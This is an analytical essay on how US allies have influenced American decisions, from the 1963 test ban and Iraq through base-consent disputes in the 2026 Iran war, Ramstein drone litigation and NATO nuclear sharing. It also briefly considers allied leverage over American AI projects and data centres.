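Macmillan had wanted a ban on nuclear tests since the late 1950s. In Washington, Eisenhower and then Kennedy leaned towards a ban, while the military chiefs, the weapons laboratories and many senators opposed one. In March 1960 Macmillan flew to the United States to persuade Eisenhower to accept a pause in small underground tests, which nobody could yet monitor reliably, and Eisenhower agreed. When Kennedy wanted to resume tests in the atmosphere in 1962, he needed Christmas Island in the Pacific, then a British possession. Macmillan let him use it but pressed him to try again for an agreement. In March 1963, with negotiations stuck, Macmillan wrote Kennedy a long letter urging a new approach to Moscow. The two leaders approached Moscow jointly the following month, and in August the three governments signed a treaty banning all tests except those underground.

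Risse writes that the British "pushed and pulled" the United States towards agreement, and the sequence of events supports him. But there were other strong causes. Kennedy had favoured a ban before he became president, radioactive fallout had alarmed the public, and the Cuban crisis had frightened both superpowers. The treaty also became possible only when Khrushchev accepted a ban that left out underground tests, which was less than the complete ban Macmillan had hoped for. Macmillan most likely helped Kennedy, who already agreed with him, to keep going when Kennedy's own officials were telling him to stop. Without Macmillan, the treaty might have come later, and perhaps not before Kennedy's death in November 1963.

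### Iraq, 2003

The best evidence on any of these cases comes from the Iraq Inquiry, chaired by Sir John Chilcot, which read the British government's secret papers and reported in 2016. In late 2001 the American government decided that removing Saddam Hussein would be its next priority after Afghanistan, while Britain still preferred to contain him. Tony Blair, the prime minister, chose to offer the Americans full support in the hope of influencing their decisions. He wrote to President Bush in July 2002, "I will be with you, whatever", in a note that neither his foreign secretary nor his defence secretary saw before he sent it.

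The Inquiry found that Blair "undoubtedly influenced" Bush's decision to take the matter to the United Nations that autumn. He failed to change Washington's other critical decisions. Britain wanted to give the weapons inspectors more time, but the United States put its military timetable first. Bush did agree to hold off until the House of Commons voted on 18 March 2003. Shortly before midnight the following night, the Americans told Blair's foreign policy adviser that they had changed the plan and would begin bombing at three in the morning.

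Blair shared even the success at the United Nations with Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, who was pressing for the same thing against the vice president, Dick Cheney. This fits the Inquiry's general conclusion that influence is hard to establish even in retrospect, and that allies are most likely to make a difference when they take one side of an argument among Americans. Contributors to a discussion at H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for historians and security scholars, think that the Inquiry undervalued Blair. William Inboden, who had worked on Bush's national security staff, stresses how much the president relied on Blair to think through the dangers after the attacks of September 2001. The forum's introduction adds that, without hindsight, the turn to the United Nations was plainly consequential. It did bring the inspectors back and delay the war by months, and although it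 didn't prevent the war, Blair had not asked for that.

Blair might have got more from the United States if he had asked for more. The Americans wanted British bases and special forces, and above all they wanted not to appear to be acting alone, but they didn't strictly need the large army that Britain sent. Blair decided not to make British aims, such as a satisfactory plan for governing Iraq after the war, conditions for taking part. The Iraq Inquiry doubts that setting conditions would have done lasting harm. Britain and the United States had kept cooperating despite disagreements over Suez and Vietnam, and French and German opposition to the Iraq war did no lasting damage either. *The UK Issues a Devastating Critique of Tony Blair’s Support*, in The Nation, quotes the Inquiry as saying that Blair "overestimated his ability to influence US decisions on Iraq". Turkey changed the invasion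 plan more than Britain did, because its parliament refused to let American ground troops cross the country.

During the occupation of Iraq, Britain shared legal responsibility for the country with the United States. Britain had proposed written rules for joint decisions but did not insist on them. The American-led authority in Baghdad then excluded British officials from discussions of oil policy and from decisions on how to spend Iraq's development fund. The Iraq Inquiry advised agreeing in writing on who decides what before sharing responsibility, and reconsidering whether to take part if the senior partner won't provide what the junior partner needs.

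### Leaving Afghanistan, 2021

In February 2020 the Trump administration promised the Taliban that all foreign troops would be out of Afghanistan by May 2021. This included the troops of NATO allies, though their governments had not signed the agreement. When Biden took office, the allies had about 7,000 troops there and the United States had 2,500.

Many allied governments wanted the American withdrawal from Afghanistan to depend on a peace settlement between the Taliban and the Afghan government. They said so to Biden's secretary of state, Antony Blinken, at a NATO meeting in March 2021. Bob Woodward and Robert Costa report in *Peril* (2021) that Blinken then advised Biden to stay longer to seek a settlement. Several senior generals also wanted to keep some troops in the country. Biden decided to leave anyway. When Kabul fell in August, Boris Johnson and other leaders asked him to extend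 the evacuation beyond the end of the month, and he refused.

The allies had people in Washington arguing on their side, which is the advantage the Inquiry describes, and they still lost. Biden had opposed a long war in Afghanistan since he was vice president and had little left to learn from a debate about it. The allies also had nothing to bargain with. They could hardly threaten to bring their troops home from a war he was trying to end, and they couldn't easily stay without American aircraft and logistics. Ben Wallace, the British defence secretary, looked for partners who would stay without the United States and found none.

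### Greenland, January 2026

President Trump had said since before his second term began that the United States must have Greenland, a self-governing part of Denmark, and had refused to rule out force. In January 2026 several European countries sent small groups of soldiers there in support of Denmark. On 17 January Trump announced tariffs on Denmark and seven other European allies, starting at 10 per cent in February and rising to 25 per cent in June. They would stay until there was a deal for the island. European leaders refused to discuss a sale, and the European Union prepared to retaliate with tariffs on about 93 billion euros of American goods. On 21 January, at Davos, Trump said he would not use force. Later that day, after meeting NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, he announced the "framework" of a future deal and withdrew the tariffs.

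The allies' wishes were clear, and Trump retreated within four days. But American share prices had fallen by about 2 per cent on 20 January, Republican senators were objecting in public, and polls showed that most Americans did not want to take Greenland. Trump also often opens with a threat that he later drops, so he may never have meant to carry this one out. European resistance was probably still part of the cause. Investors feared a trade war with Europe, and they would have worried less if they had expected the Europeans to give in. Trump also gave up fairly little by retreating, because a 1951 agreement already allowed the United States a large military presence on the island.

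The episode doesn't fit Risse's argument well. He expects democracies to avoid using economic power against each other and to make excuses when they do, as Eisenhower did for the British within days of the Suez ceasefire. Trump threatened eight allies openly and made no excuses. If the allies changed his mind, it was by making the threat expensive, as a realist would expect.

### A count across many disputes

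Six cases that scholars and journalists already find interesting are a poor sample. Michael Beckley's *The Myth of Entangling Alliances* (2015) uses a much larger one to study a related question, how often alliances draw the United States into conflicts it would otherwise avoid. According to a review at H-Diplo/ISSF, it covers all 188 disputes between 1948 and 2010 in which the United States and another state threatened or used military force. Beckley found evidence that an ally pulled America in for only five conflicts, which made up 18 of the disputes, or just under a tenth: two crises over Taiwan, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. Even in these conflicts the evidence was mixed, because American leaders had other reasons to act. Beckley concludes that Americans should blame their unwise wars on their own politics rather than their allies.

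The result counts against the idea that allies often steer the United States into war. Beckley believes that allies encourage it to stay out of wars, but his count can't measure how often they succeed, because it excludes disputes that allies helped to prevent. It also leaves out smaller matters, such as dates and procedures, on which Britain had the most success in 2002 and 2003.

### When influence appears

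Allies did best when the president was still undecided, or when he already agreed with them and faced resistance at home. Macmillan had Kennedy's sympathy on the test ban, and Blair had Powell on his side in 2002. An ally that wants the United States to test an AI system for longer before American forces use it should find out who in Washington already wants the same, and whether the president has committed himself. If he has, as Biden had on Afghanistan, sympathetic officials won't be enough.

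How much the ally asked for also mattered. Bush was willing to wait for a vote in London but not to give up the war. In the imagined cyber attack through Amsterdam, the Dutch would have a reasonable chance of getting the Americans to use another route or wait a few days, but a poor chance of stopping an attack that the White House thought important. Their chances improve if the Americans need something from them and believe that getting it depends on how the United States behaves. Blair had something Bush wanted but had in effect promised it in advance. A government that offers data centres or specialist equipment for an American AI project without conditions would be doing the same.

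To influence a decision, an ally must also know that it is coming, unless American officials anticipate the ally's objection. They are more likely to do so if its government has caused them trouble before. After January 2026, an American planner has more reason to expect resistance from Denmark than from an ally that always gives way, and that expectation could affect a secret AI operation even if the Danes never hear about it.

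Risse describes habits of consultation that developed between governments, but companies make many of the decisions about frontier models. Their chief executives do not have to face allies at the NATO council and may never have met an allied defence minister. The same questions still apply to them: whether their colleagues are divided, whether the release date can still move, how much a change would cost, and whether they need anything from the country making the request.

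## Consent to the use of bases on allied soil

A host nation, meaning a country where another state keeps forces, weapons or facilities, can sometimes make an operation unlawful or impractical by refusing consent. Turkey changed the plan for invading Iraq in 2003 by keeping American ground troops off its territory, without persuading anybody in Washington. American forces also use the territory of many other allies. Europe alone hosts about 40 American bases and 80,000 service personnel, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site summarising a Wall Street Journal report.

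### Where the veto comes from

International law forbids a state to operate its forces from another state's territory without permission. This rule follows from sovereignty, so the host doesn't need a treaty clause to establish it. Under the Definition of Aggression that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1974, visiting forces that break the conditions of their stay may commit aggression against their host. The definition also gives hosts a reason to ask how visiting forces will use their bases. Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) explains that a state must not let another state use its territory for aggression against a third country, and that a host that agrees to an unlawful attack may share legal responsibility for it.

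A host country's legal rights cannot by themselves remove foreign forces that refuse to leave. Cuba has objected to the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay since the early 1960s, but under a 1934 treaty the lease ends only if both governments agree or the United States abandons the base. The terms of a basing agreement therefore matter, because they settle which uses the host has already approved, which need a new request, and how either side can end the arrangement.

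A base also depends on the country around it for electricity, fuel, roads and civilian workers. When Spain refused the use of its bases for the Iran war in March 2026, President Trump said that "we could just fly in and use it" (Hussein and Naishadham, 2026, *Trump threatens to cut off trade with Spain*). American aircraft could probably have landed, but running a bombing campaign for weeks would have been much harder if Spain had cut off fuel and closed the roads, and using the bases by force would also have harmed NATO. Trump added that "we don't have to", and by the time he spoke more than a dozen American aircraft had already left.

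### What four agreements require

| Host | Uses that need its agreement | Uses that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Britain (1951–52) | Use of the bases in an emergency, by "joint decision" | Keeping forces there on alert |
| Spain (1988) | Anything beyond the purposes of the agreement | Purposes within it, such as NATO defence |
| Japan (1960) | Combat operations from Japan and major changes in forces or equipment, by "prior consultation" | Defending Japan; under a secret understanding, responding to a sudden attack in Korea |
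| Australia (Pine Gap) | Each capability at the site, by "full knowledge and concurrence" | Individual tasks |

The British formula grew out of the same worries about the atomic bomb that took Attlee to Washington in December 1950. His government reached an understanding about the bases in October 1951, and Truman and Churchill published it in a communiqué the following January (Truman Library, 1952). It provided that the use of the bases in an emergency "would be a matter for joint decision" in light of the circumstances at the time. The staff study in FRUS quotes this alongside Truman's earlier statement about the bomb, in which he offered only to keep the prime minister informed. Britain got something close to a right of consent over the use of airfields on its own soil, but only notification about the American bomb.

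The two governments never defined an emergency or wrote down what would happen if they disagreed. If a decision had to be joint, either could presumably block it. In a conversation recorded in a document held by the National Security Archive, Anthony Eden, Churchill's foreign secretary, spoke of a "commitment for prior agreement". He wanted it in general terms that didn't single out atomic weapons, so it can also cover ordinary bombing. In December 1957 an MP asked which part of the understanding governed the American bombers on fifteen-minute alert in Britain. According to Hansard (1957), the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, replied that it concerned the use of the bases, not the readiness of the forces there. Britain therefore had a say in whether the bombers attacked from its soil, but not in their level of alert.

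Spain had much less say under General Franco, whose government signed the first basing agreement in 1953. A secret note let the United States use the bases against evident communist aggression after no more than an urgent exchange of information. A democratic Spain negotiated the present agreement, which dates from 1988. It requires the Spanish government's prior authorisation for any use beyond the agreement's own purposes, and HuffPost's *EEUU retira aviones de Rota y Morón tras la negativa de España* notes that sovereignty and the final authorisation rest with the Spanish state. Spain can enforce this fairly well because it sees the flight plans, but it has more trouble telling what a flight is for. The Aviationist (2026), an aviation news site, points out that American transport aircraft fly to and from the Middle East every day in peacetime, so Spain can't easily distinguish flights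 that serve a war from those that supply an ordinary garrison.

In Japan, the notes that the two governments exchanged in January 1960 promise only prior consultation. President Eisenhower went further in a joint communiqué with the Japanese prime minister, Nobusuke Kishi, saying that he had no intention of acting against Japan's wishes on matters that required consultation. Japanese governments have presented this to their public as a veto. But a secret minute from the same year allowed American forces to fight from Japan without first consulting its government if North Korea attacked UN forces in South Korea. A panel of scholars appointed by the Japanese foreign ministry confirmed the minute in 2010. The two governments have also interpreted the requirement to consult on "combat operations" narrowly. During the Vietnam War, American ships and aircraft left Japan and received their combat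 orders later, and both governments treated the departures as mere movement that didn't require consultation. Japan relies on the United States to recognise when consultation is due, and Japan says Washington has never asked for it.

Australia is far better placed to check what happens at Pine Gap, a ground station near Alice Springs for American satellites that intercept signals and detect missile launches, than Japan is at an American airfield. Australians work throughout the station and hold senior posts, but their government does not approve every task. In October 1973 the United States used another station in Australia, North West Cape, to pass on its worldwide military alert, and the Australian government found out afterwards. Later governments insisted that such sites operate only with their "full knowledge and concurrence". The defence minister Stephen Smith told parliament in 2013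 that full knowledge means Australia understands in detail what each capability at the site does, and concurrence means it approves of having the capability there, but not necessarily of each task. The arrangement therefore requires no further Australian consent if the station helps to locate a man whom an American drone then kills.

### Britain and Spain in the Iran war

Before the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Britain had refused to help. *The Times* reported on 19 February that the White House was planning to use Fairford, in Gloucestershire, and Diego Garcia, a British-controlled island in the Indian Ocean, and that Britain had not given permission. TWZ's *U.K. Denying U.S. Use Of Key Bases Would Impact Bombers’ Role* reports that Washington had avoided this question the previous June. Britain had said then that it would have to approve any use of Diego Garcia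 in a raid on Iran. The United States never asked for that approval, and instead flew its bombers from Missouri and informed Britain beforehand.

This time Britain refused mainly on legal grounds. Just Security's *The United Kingdom's Use of Force Against Iran* cites reports that the attorney general feared Britain would be complicit in an unlawful attack. Then Iran fired on Gulf states that had not attacked it, and on 1 March the prime minister accepted a new, narrower American request. Starmer (2026) said in *PM statement on Iran* that the request was for the "specific and limited" purpose of destroying the missiles in their depots or at their launchers. The published legal advice confined the strikes to missile sites involved in attacks on countries that had stayed out of the war. Chatham House points out that, under this wording, aircraft from British bases could not strike Iran to protect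 Israel or even American forces.

Ministers widened the permission on 20 March to cover strikes on sites used to attack ships in the Strait of Hormuz, according to Arab News' *UK approves US use of British bases to strike Iran missile sites* (2026). Al Arabiya's *New UK PM Burnham approves use of UK bases* (2026) reported that Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, continued the policy in July, after a pause in American operations.

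Britain could set this limit more easily than it could check compliance with it. Drone Wars UK's *The use of Fairford air base for US military strikes against Iran* (2026) describes the difficulty in most detail, though the group campaigns against the use of the base and opposed the war. An American operations centre assigns the targets, possibly after the bombers have taken off, as happened with some flights from Fairford in 2003. British officers in a coalition headquarters can hold a "red card" that lets them stop British aircraft from carrying out a strike, but they probably couldn't stop an American strike. Most bombers flew without appearing on public flight trackers, and screens at the base hid the loading of weapons. The defence ministry would not say whether it approved the target list or checked it later. When an MP asked about permissions at another British base, the minister replied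 that Britain grants them case by case and doesn't comment on foreign military operations (Carns, *USA*, 2026).

British officials may have known more than they said. But even an honest American planner would have struggled to apply the rule because, as Chatham House observes, the same Iranian missile site might fire at a Gulf state one day and at Israel or an American base the next. The rule also covered only aircraft using the British bases, so the United States could hit targets it excluded with a bomber from Missouri or an aircraft from a carrier. Drone Wars UK notes that using Fairford for "defensive" missions freed other bases and aircraft for the rest of the war.

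Spain refused outright to let the United States use its bases for attacks on Iran. Its foreign minister, José Manuel Albares, said that the United States could not use the Rota naval base or the Morón air base for anything outside the agreement or contrary to the UN Charter. Reuters' *Spain refuses to let US use bases for Iran attacks* (2026) counted fifteen American aircraft, mostly refuelling tankers, leaving the two bases after the war began. At least seven landed at Ramstein in Germany. On 4 March the White House said that Spain had agreed to cooperate, but the Spanish defence minister, Margarita Robles, denied it, as WYSU's *A rift between Spain and Trump widens over Spanish opposition* (2026) reported. On 30 March she announced that Spanish airspace was also closed to aircraft involved in the war and, according to the Associated Press, told reporters that the Americans had known this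 from the beginning.

Spain refused the use of its bases for every mission in the war, so it didn't have to distinguish between targets. Anyone with a flight tracker could see that the tankers had left. Britain's permission was limited, so someone had to establish the intended target of each American bomber sortie. Limited permission may give an ally more influence than a refusal, because the United States has a reason to accept the conditions, but the ally then depends on information that the United States holds.

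### Whether refusal constrained the war

Neither refusal prevented the attack. The United States opened the war while both countries were saying no.

Spain's closure of its bases and airspace may have affected how the United States fought, but it did not stop American bombers from using other routes. According to The Aviationist, American planners had reportedly considered basing bombers at Morón, which would have given them a fairly direct route along the Mediterranean. The bombers went to Fairford instead, which added many hours to each flight. Some flew south over France, and others flew over the Atlantic, past Portugal. Lajes, a Portuguese base in the Azores, stayed open to American aircraft in transit. B-2 bombers from Missouri passed through the Strait of Gibraltar, where international law guarantees passage, and Spanish air traffic controllers kept them clear of other traffic.

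Longer flights mean that each aircraft can make fewer attacks, needs more tankers and wears out its crew. Iran's border is about 2,500 miles from Fairford and 6,500 from Missouri, by TWZ's figures, so a round trip from Missouri is some 8,000 miles longer. TWZ predicted before the war that losing both Fairford and Diego Garcia would reduce the bombers' role in a long campaign. Britain changed its mind a day after the war began, so the size of that reduction is unknown. The limit on targets may also have had some effect. Christoph Bergs of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence research institute, thought it might keep the number of flights from Britain modest, according to RUSI's *UK confirms US military now using British bases for operations against Iran* (2026).

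According to Hvylya, the Wall Street Journal reported that political dissent across Europe had largely failed to constrain operations. NATO's American commander told senators that most European allies had been "extremely supportive". He had an interest in saying so, but the aircraft movements fit his claim. Muller (2026), in *Spain responds to reported US plans to punish NATO allies*, lists France and Italy with Spain as countries that refused to let their bases or airspace be used for attacks on Iran, yet flight trackers showed an American bomber from Fairford heading south over France on 13 March. France may have been less strict in practice than in public.

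Much the same thing had happened in April 1986, when President Reagan decided to bomb Libya in response to a terrorist attack in Berlin, partly with F-111 bombers from bases in England. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, questioned him about the targets and the legal grounds, and agreed to the use of the bases once he had assured her that the raid would concentrate on targets linked to terrorism. France and Spain would not let the bombers cross their territory (the Associated Press names France and Italy). The bombers flew round Spain and through the Strait of Gibraltar, which added well over two thousand miles to the round trip and required repeated refuelling in the dark. They still reached Tripoli, while aircraft from American carriers, which did not need a host country, struck other targets.

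Turkey's refusal had more effect in 2003 because Turkey was harder to replace. In 1986 and 2026 the United States could use another country's runway, and Britain supplied one. In 2003 an armoured division needed a land route into northern Iraq, and no other neighbour offered a usable one. The Americans had to send the division to Kuwait instead, and it arrived too late for the opening of the invasion. Even so, Turkey's refusal only changed how the war began.

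### The price of refusing

On 3 March 2026 Trump said he would cut off all trade with Spain. Hussein and Naishadham pointed out that it was unclear how he could, since the European Union negotiates trade for all 27 members, and the EU said it would protect its interests. Trade continued normally over the following months. Trump repeated the order at a NATO summit in Ankara on 8 July (Pamuk and Latona, 2026, *Trump orders halt to US trade with Spain over NATO spending, Iran*). By then he was also complaining that Spain would not commit to NATO's new defence spending target. Madrid called relations "calm" and "positive" (Xu, 2026, *Spain plays down Trump’s trade embargo threat, saying there is ‘no tension’*).

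In April an American official told Reuters about an internal Pentagon email on ways to punish unhelpful allies. Muller reports that one option was to suspend Spain from NATO, although the treaty has no procedure for this. Another was to review American support for Britain's claim to the Falkland Islands, so Britain's later permission had evidently not made up for its first refusal. *The Times* had also linked that refusal to Trump's decision to oppose an agreement he had previously backed between Britain and Mauritius over Diego Garcia.

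In July, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the United States might withdraw about 2,000 troops from Spain as punishment, according to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (*США могут вывести из Испании около двух тысяч военных, пишут СМИ*, 2026). Four weeks later, *U.S. Expanding B-52 Bomber Capacity At Moron Air Base In Spain* (Altman and Trevithick, 2026) reported that the United States was investing in more room for heavy bombers at one of the two bases Spain had closed to the war. Whoever approved that work evidently expected the bases to be useful again.

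Sánchez lost an early election on 29 November 2026, according to VietNamNet's *Ông Trump lên tiếng sau thất bại bầu cử*, which cites Al Jazeera. The conservative Popular Party, whose leaders had backed the American campaign in March, won the most seats. Sánchez's minority government had struggled for months to pass laws, notably on housing, so the election was hardly a vote on the bases. But under the agreement, the government in office decides whether to authorise their use, and a different government may consent.

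By the summer, Spain seems to have suffered fairly little from its refusal, apart from uncertainty. EU membership probably helped, since a real embargo on Spain would have started a dispute with the whole bloc. Japan or Australia could not count on that protection.

### Ramstein and people abroad

Some of the tankers that left Spain landed at Ramstein, a base in Germany whose use in drone strikes Yemeni families had been challenging in German courts for more than ten years. In 2012 an American drone killed two members of the bin Ali Jaber family in the village of Khashamer. A pilot in the United States can't reach a drone over Yemen by direct radio. According to A2 News' *Constitutional Court*, the signal travels by optical cable to Ramstein, which relays it towards the aircraft. The survivors argued that Germany had failed to protect their right to life by allowing the relay. They did not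 ask the court to judge the American pilot.

In 2019 the Higher Administrative Court in Münster partly agreed. According to *Federal Administrative Court rules that the United States may continue to use* (2021), on the University of Bonn's GPIL site about German practice in international law, the court ordered the government to make sure that the Americans used Ramstein for strikes in Yemen only in accordance with international law, and to press them if necessary. It did not order the government to close the relay. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the judgment in 2020. *No responsibility, no consequences*, by ECCHR, the human rights organisation that supported the plaintiffs, reports that the judges found that Germany had already taken sufficient diplomatic steps. They also found that passing on data, with no decision made on German soil, was too weak a link between Germany and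 the strikes.

In its ruling of 15 July 2025, the Federal Constitutional Court recognised that Germany has a general duty to protect fundamental human rights and the core rules of humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, even where the danger arises abroad. This can become a concrete duty towards a particular foreigner in another country if there is both a "sufficient connection" to the German state, as the Associated Press' *Top German court rejects case over U.S. drone strikes in Yemen* (2025) reported, and a serious risk that the other state is systematically violating international law.

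The complaint failed because the judges, relying on the lower courts' findings, saw no serious danger of systematic violations. osna.fm's *Germany Dismisses Key Drone Surveillance Legal Challenge* notes that they therefore left open whether Germany was responsible for the drone operations. The test is demanding, since even several unlawful strikes might not count as systematic. Still, the court accepted that a host country can have a duty to people whom an ally attacks from its territory, and a later plaintiff with better evidence could rely on that.

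The plaintiffs' organisation insisted that the United States could not fly combat drones in Yemen without Ramstein's data, according to Al-Monitor's *German court rejects Yemenis claim over US strikes* (2025). If so, Germany had a practical veto over those flights, which no German government used. That veto was stronger than the one Spain had over the bombing of Iran, at least until the Americans built another relay.

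### Data centres and models run from America

An allied host can veto an operation that needs its base if no other willing host can offer a similar one. Its refusal may also stop an attack that the United States wants to make next week, even if the United States could work around the refusal within a year.

Data centres on allied soil share some of these features. They are subject to the host's law and use its electricity grid, and the host can order them to shut down. But running a finished AI model depends far less on location than flying a bomber does. The model is a set of files, and its owner can run a copy wherever suitable chips are available. When Spain closed Morón, American bombers had to fly hours longer. If the Netherlands closed a data centre to American military work, the same model could run in Virginia with a delay of about a tenth of a second.

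The host would have more leverage if it housed a cluster that was training a new model. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips working together for months, and as much electricity as a city uses. The owner can copy the half-trained model in an afternoon, but can't quickly find another site with enough power and equipment available. A host could therefore delay the work by many months if spare capacity were scarce. It would lose most of that leverage once training ended and the company copied the model to America. Some finished systems also need a nearby site. An AI that steers drones may need computers close enough to respond without delay, and their host would then be in Germany's position at Ramstein. The objection that Ramstein only passed on data would be weaker in that case, since a computer in Germany that selected targets would be doing something much closer to making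 a decision.

A host government would find it harder to check how an American customer used a data centre than to check how American bombers used Fairford. Plane-spotters photographed the bombers, but computing tasks can't be seen from outside. The host would see how much electricity the building used and how much data went in and out, but encryption would hide the rest. Putting its own people inside, as Australia does at Pine Gap, might work better if they could see individual tasks and their government could refuse some of them. A commercial data centre usually has no such arrangement. A company leases land and signs contracts for power, and no agreement between governments lists the uses that need consent. Without such an agreement, the host could still close the whole building, but that might also cut off the hospitals and businesses that use it.

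If the United States runs a model entirely at home, it needs no allied base, so allies have no use of a base to refuse. They can withhold only what an operation uses abroad, such as the rented servers near Amsterdam in the imagined cyber attack. A Dutch refusal would stop that attack only if every other suitable host also refused, or if the target could be reached only through Amsterdam.

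## Nuclear sharing: joint planning, American authorisation

Under NATO's nuclear sharing arrangement, some allies host American nuclear bombs and provide aircraft and crews to deliver them. The United States keeps an estimated 10 to 15 bombs at Volkel, an air base in the south of the Netherlands, and in a war Dutch pilots would drop them from Dutch aircraft. The Netherlands therefore has a more direct role in using these bombs than it would have in using an AI model running in Virginia. Nuclear sharing is an obvious precedent for giving allies shared control of a powerful American technology, but they have a much larger share in the planning and delivery than in the decision to use a bomb.

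### The bombs, the codes and the aircraft

The United States had about 100 nuclear bombs in Europe in early 2026, according to *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). Kristensen and Korda's team tracks nuclear forces for the Federation of American Scientists, and has to estimate the numbers because governments keep them secret. The figures for each base below come from *Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2023). The information about aircraft comes mostly from *FT article on expanding NATO nuclear sharing* (Alberque, 2026), a blog post by a former NATO official.

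| Base | Bombs (estimate) | Who would deliver them |
|---|---|---|
| Kleine Brogel, Belgium | 10–15 | Belgian F-16s |
| Büchel, Germany | 10–15 | German Tornados |
| Volkel, Netherlands | 10–15 | Dutch F-35s |
| Ghedi, Italy | 10–15 | Italian Tornados |
| Aviano, Italy | 20–30 | American F-16s |
| Incirlik, Turkey | 20–30 | American aircraft, which would have to fly in first |
| Lakenheath, Britain | Unknown, possibly none | American F-15s and F-35s |

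Roughly half of the bombs therefore need no allied pilot.

Nobody outside government can be sure whether American nuclear bombs are back at RAF Lakenheath. In *Yes, US nuclear weapons have returned to RAF Lakenheath*, Alberque argues that the United States flew bombs there in July 2025, the first since it removed the last ones in 2008. Johns (2025), in *Incomplete Upgrades at RAF Lakenheath Raise Questions About Suspected US Nuclear Deployment*, found that the base still lacked security and command systems that American budget documents describe as necessary for a nuclear mission. Britain also plans to buy twelve F-35As and use them to carry American nuclear bombs. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *The changing nuclear landscape in Europe*, expect that to begin in the mid-2030s.

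The United States owns all of these bombs and guards them in peacetime. They are stored in vaults under the floors of aircraft shelters. At each allied air force's base, an American squadron looks after them and would hand them over if ordered. Each bomb has a Permissive Action Link, an electronic lock that keeps it from exploding until someone enters a code. The United States controls the codes, so a Dutch crew that seized a bomb could not use it. On modern versions of the lock, too many wrong attempts disable the bomb.

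Each host has signed several agreements with the United States. One lets the two countries exchange nuclear information, another covers the storage, custody and release of the bombs, and a third gives the two air forces their detailed instructions. The Dutch version of the third is code-named Toy Chest. Its contents are secret, so Dutch voters can't read what their government has promised to do with the bombs at Volkel, or what the United States has promised to consult it about first.

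### From a request to a dropped bomb

Suppose that Russia has invaded Lithuania and NATO's military commander in Europe, who has always been an American, wants to use a bomb from Volkel. The real procedures are secret, but the public evidence suggests roughly these steps:

1. **Request.** The commander or a member government proposes the strike. Allies give their views, and NATO gives "special weight" to those of the countries that would supply the bomb, the aircraft and the base. The commander can withdraw the proposal.
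2. **Allied approval.** The proposal goes to the Nuclear Planning Group, in which every NATO member except France has a seat. It decides by consensus, so any of the 31 governments can keep the strike from becoming a NATO mission.
3. **American authorisation.** Only the president can authorise the use of an American bomb. If he refuses, the strike is off, even if every ally wants it.
4. **Release.** The American squadron at Volkel unlocks the vault, hands over the bomb and supplies what the crew needs to arm it. The United States can still stop here.
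5. **Take-off.** Dutch ground crew load the bomb and a Dutch pilot flies it. The Dutch government can order them to stay on the ground.
6. **Flight.** Other allies may refuel the aircraft, escort it or attack the air defences in its way. They can refuse, and countries along the route can close their airspace. This makes the mission more dangerous but may not prevent it.

A NATO fact sheet from 2022 adds the British prime minister to the third step. Kristensen and colleagues cannot see why an American bomb would need British authorisation. They also doubt that 31 governments would agree to use nuclear weapons unless a member had already suffered a nuclear attack, or that there would be time to ask them all once a nuclear war had begun.

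### Refusing to deliver, and stopping the United States

Under this procedure the Dutch have an effective veto over their own part, because Dutch pilots don't fly if the cabinet in The Hague says no. *A Nuclear Veto?* (2025), by Jacklyn Majnemer, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, gives the fullest public answer to whether the Dutch can also stop the United States from using the bomb. It concludes that allies have limited practical means of stopping the United States if it decides to use these weapons alone.

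She asks what the United States has promised and what allies could physically do, both for NATO as a whole and for the countries that host the bombs. Her sources are declassified records, histories of the Cold War, NATO's public statements and outside estimates of where the bombs are. She acknowledges that much of the evidence about present arrangements is secret, so she has to infer some of what allies could do today from the bombs' locations and who flies the aircraft.

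The promise to NATO as a whole is the consensus rule in the 2022 fact sheet. *The United Kingdom returns to nuclear sharing with the US*, from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, describes the rule in the same way. But if an ally such as Norway withheld its consent, the United States would mainly lose the help that other allies give to nuclear flights. American tankers and escorts could replace that help, and some allies might still provide it.

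Some host countries have obtained stronger promises. Italy bargained hard for a 1962 agreement that the two governments would decide together on any use of the American weapons there. Britain got a more detailed procedure for joint decisions in 1958, after MPs complained that the existing understanding was vague. West Germany got only limited consultation, in 1968. Even a promise of joint authorisation can have little practical effect, as Canada's case shows. Lester Pearson told Canadians in 1963 that "a Canadian finger would be on the safety catch" of American warheads in Canada, and as prime minister he obtained joint authorisation over the objections of his own military. But in 1965 the two governments agreed that the NORAD commander could skip Canadian authorisation in an emergency, such as a Soviet attack on North America. Because the warheads were for shooting down Soviet bombers, this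 exception covered nearly every situation in which they would have been used.

Hosts also have more practical power than other allies, because they control the ground around the bombs. At Volkel, though, the United States could keep the bombs from the Dutch and send its own aircraft to collect them, or move them to another country. To prevent that, the Dutch would have to close their airspace or block the runway, obstructing American troops guarding nuclear weapons during a war. Majnemer thinks it is unclear whether any host would be willing or able to do this. Her study also leaves out the rest of the American arsenal, more than three thousand warheads for submarines, land-based missiles and long-range bombers. The president can launch the missiles without an ally's runway or pilot, so he could hit the same target even if the Dutch could block any use of the bombs at Volkel.

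### Credible threats and real consensus

Majnemer argues that NATO can't have both a fully credible threat and a fully real consensus. A threat deters only if the adversary believes that NATO might carry it out, and Russia has good reason to doubt that 31 governments would all agree to do so. But if their agreement isn't required, an attack could be launched from a country that hosts the weapons but opposed their use, and Russia might retaliate against that country.

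She expects hosts to hesitate more than they did in the Cold War, when Germany was on the front line. The front line now runs through Poland and the Baltic states, which host no American bombs and worry more about whether the threat to use them is believable. In a survey she cites, taken after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, most German and Dutch respondents opposed using nuclear weapons even in response to a Russian nuclear strike. The allies who would have to deliver the bombs may therefore be the most reluctant to do so.

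During the Cold War, NATO avoided this choice by leaving its rules vague, and Majnemer notes that the alliance and its deterrent both survived. This arrangement depended on allies trusting the United States to respect their interests and keep its word. She thinks President Trump has given them reason to doubt both, by threatening Canada and Greenland and suggesting that he might defend only allies that spend enough. An ally might respond by demanding a clearer veto, or might stay quiet for fear that he would withdraw the bombs.

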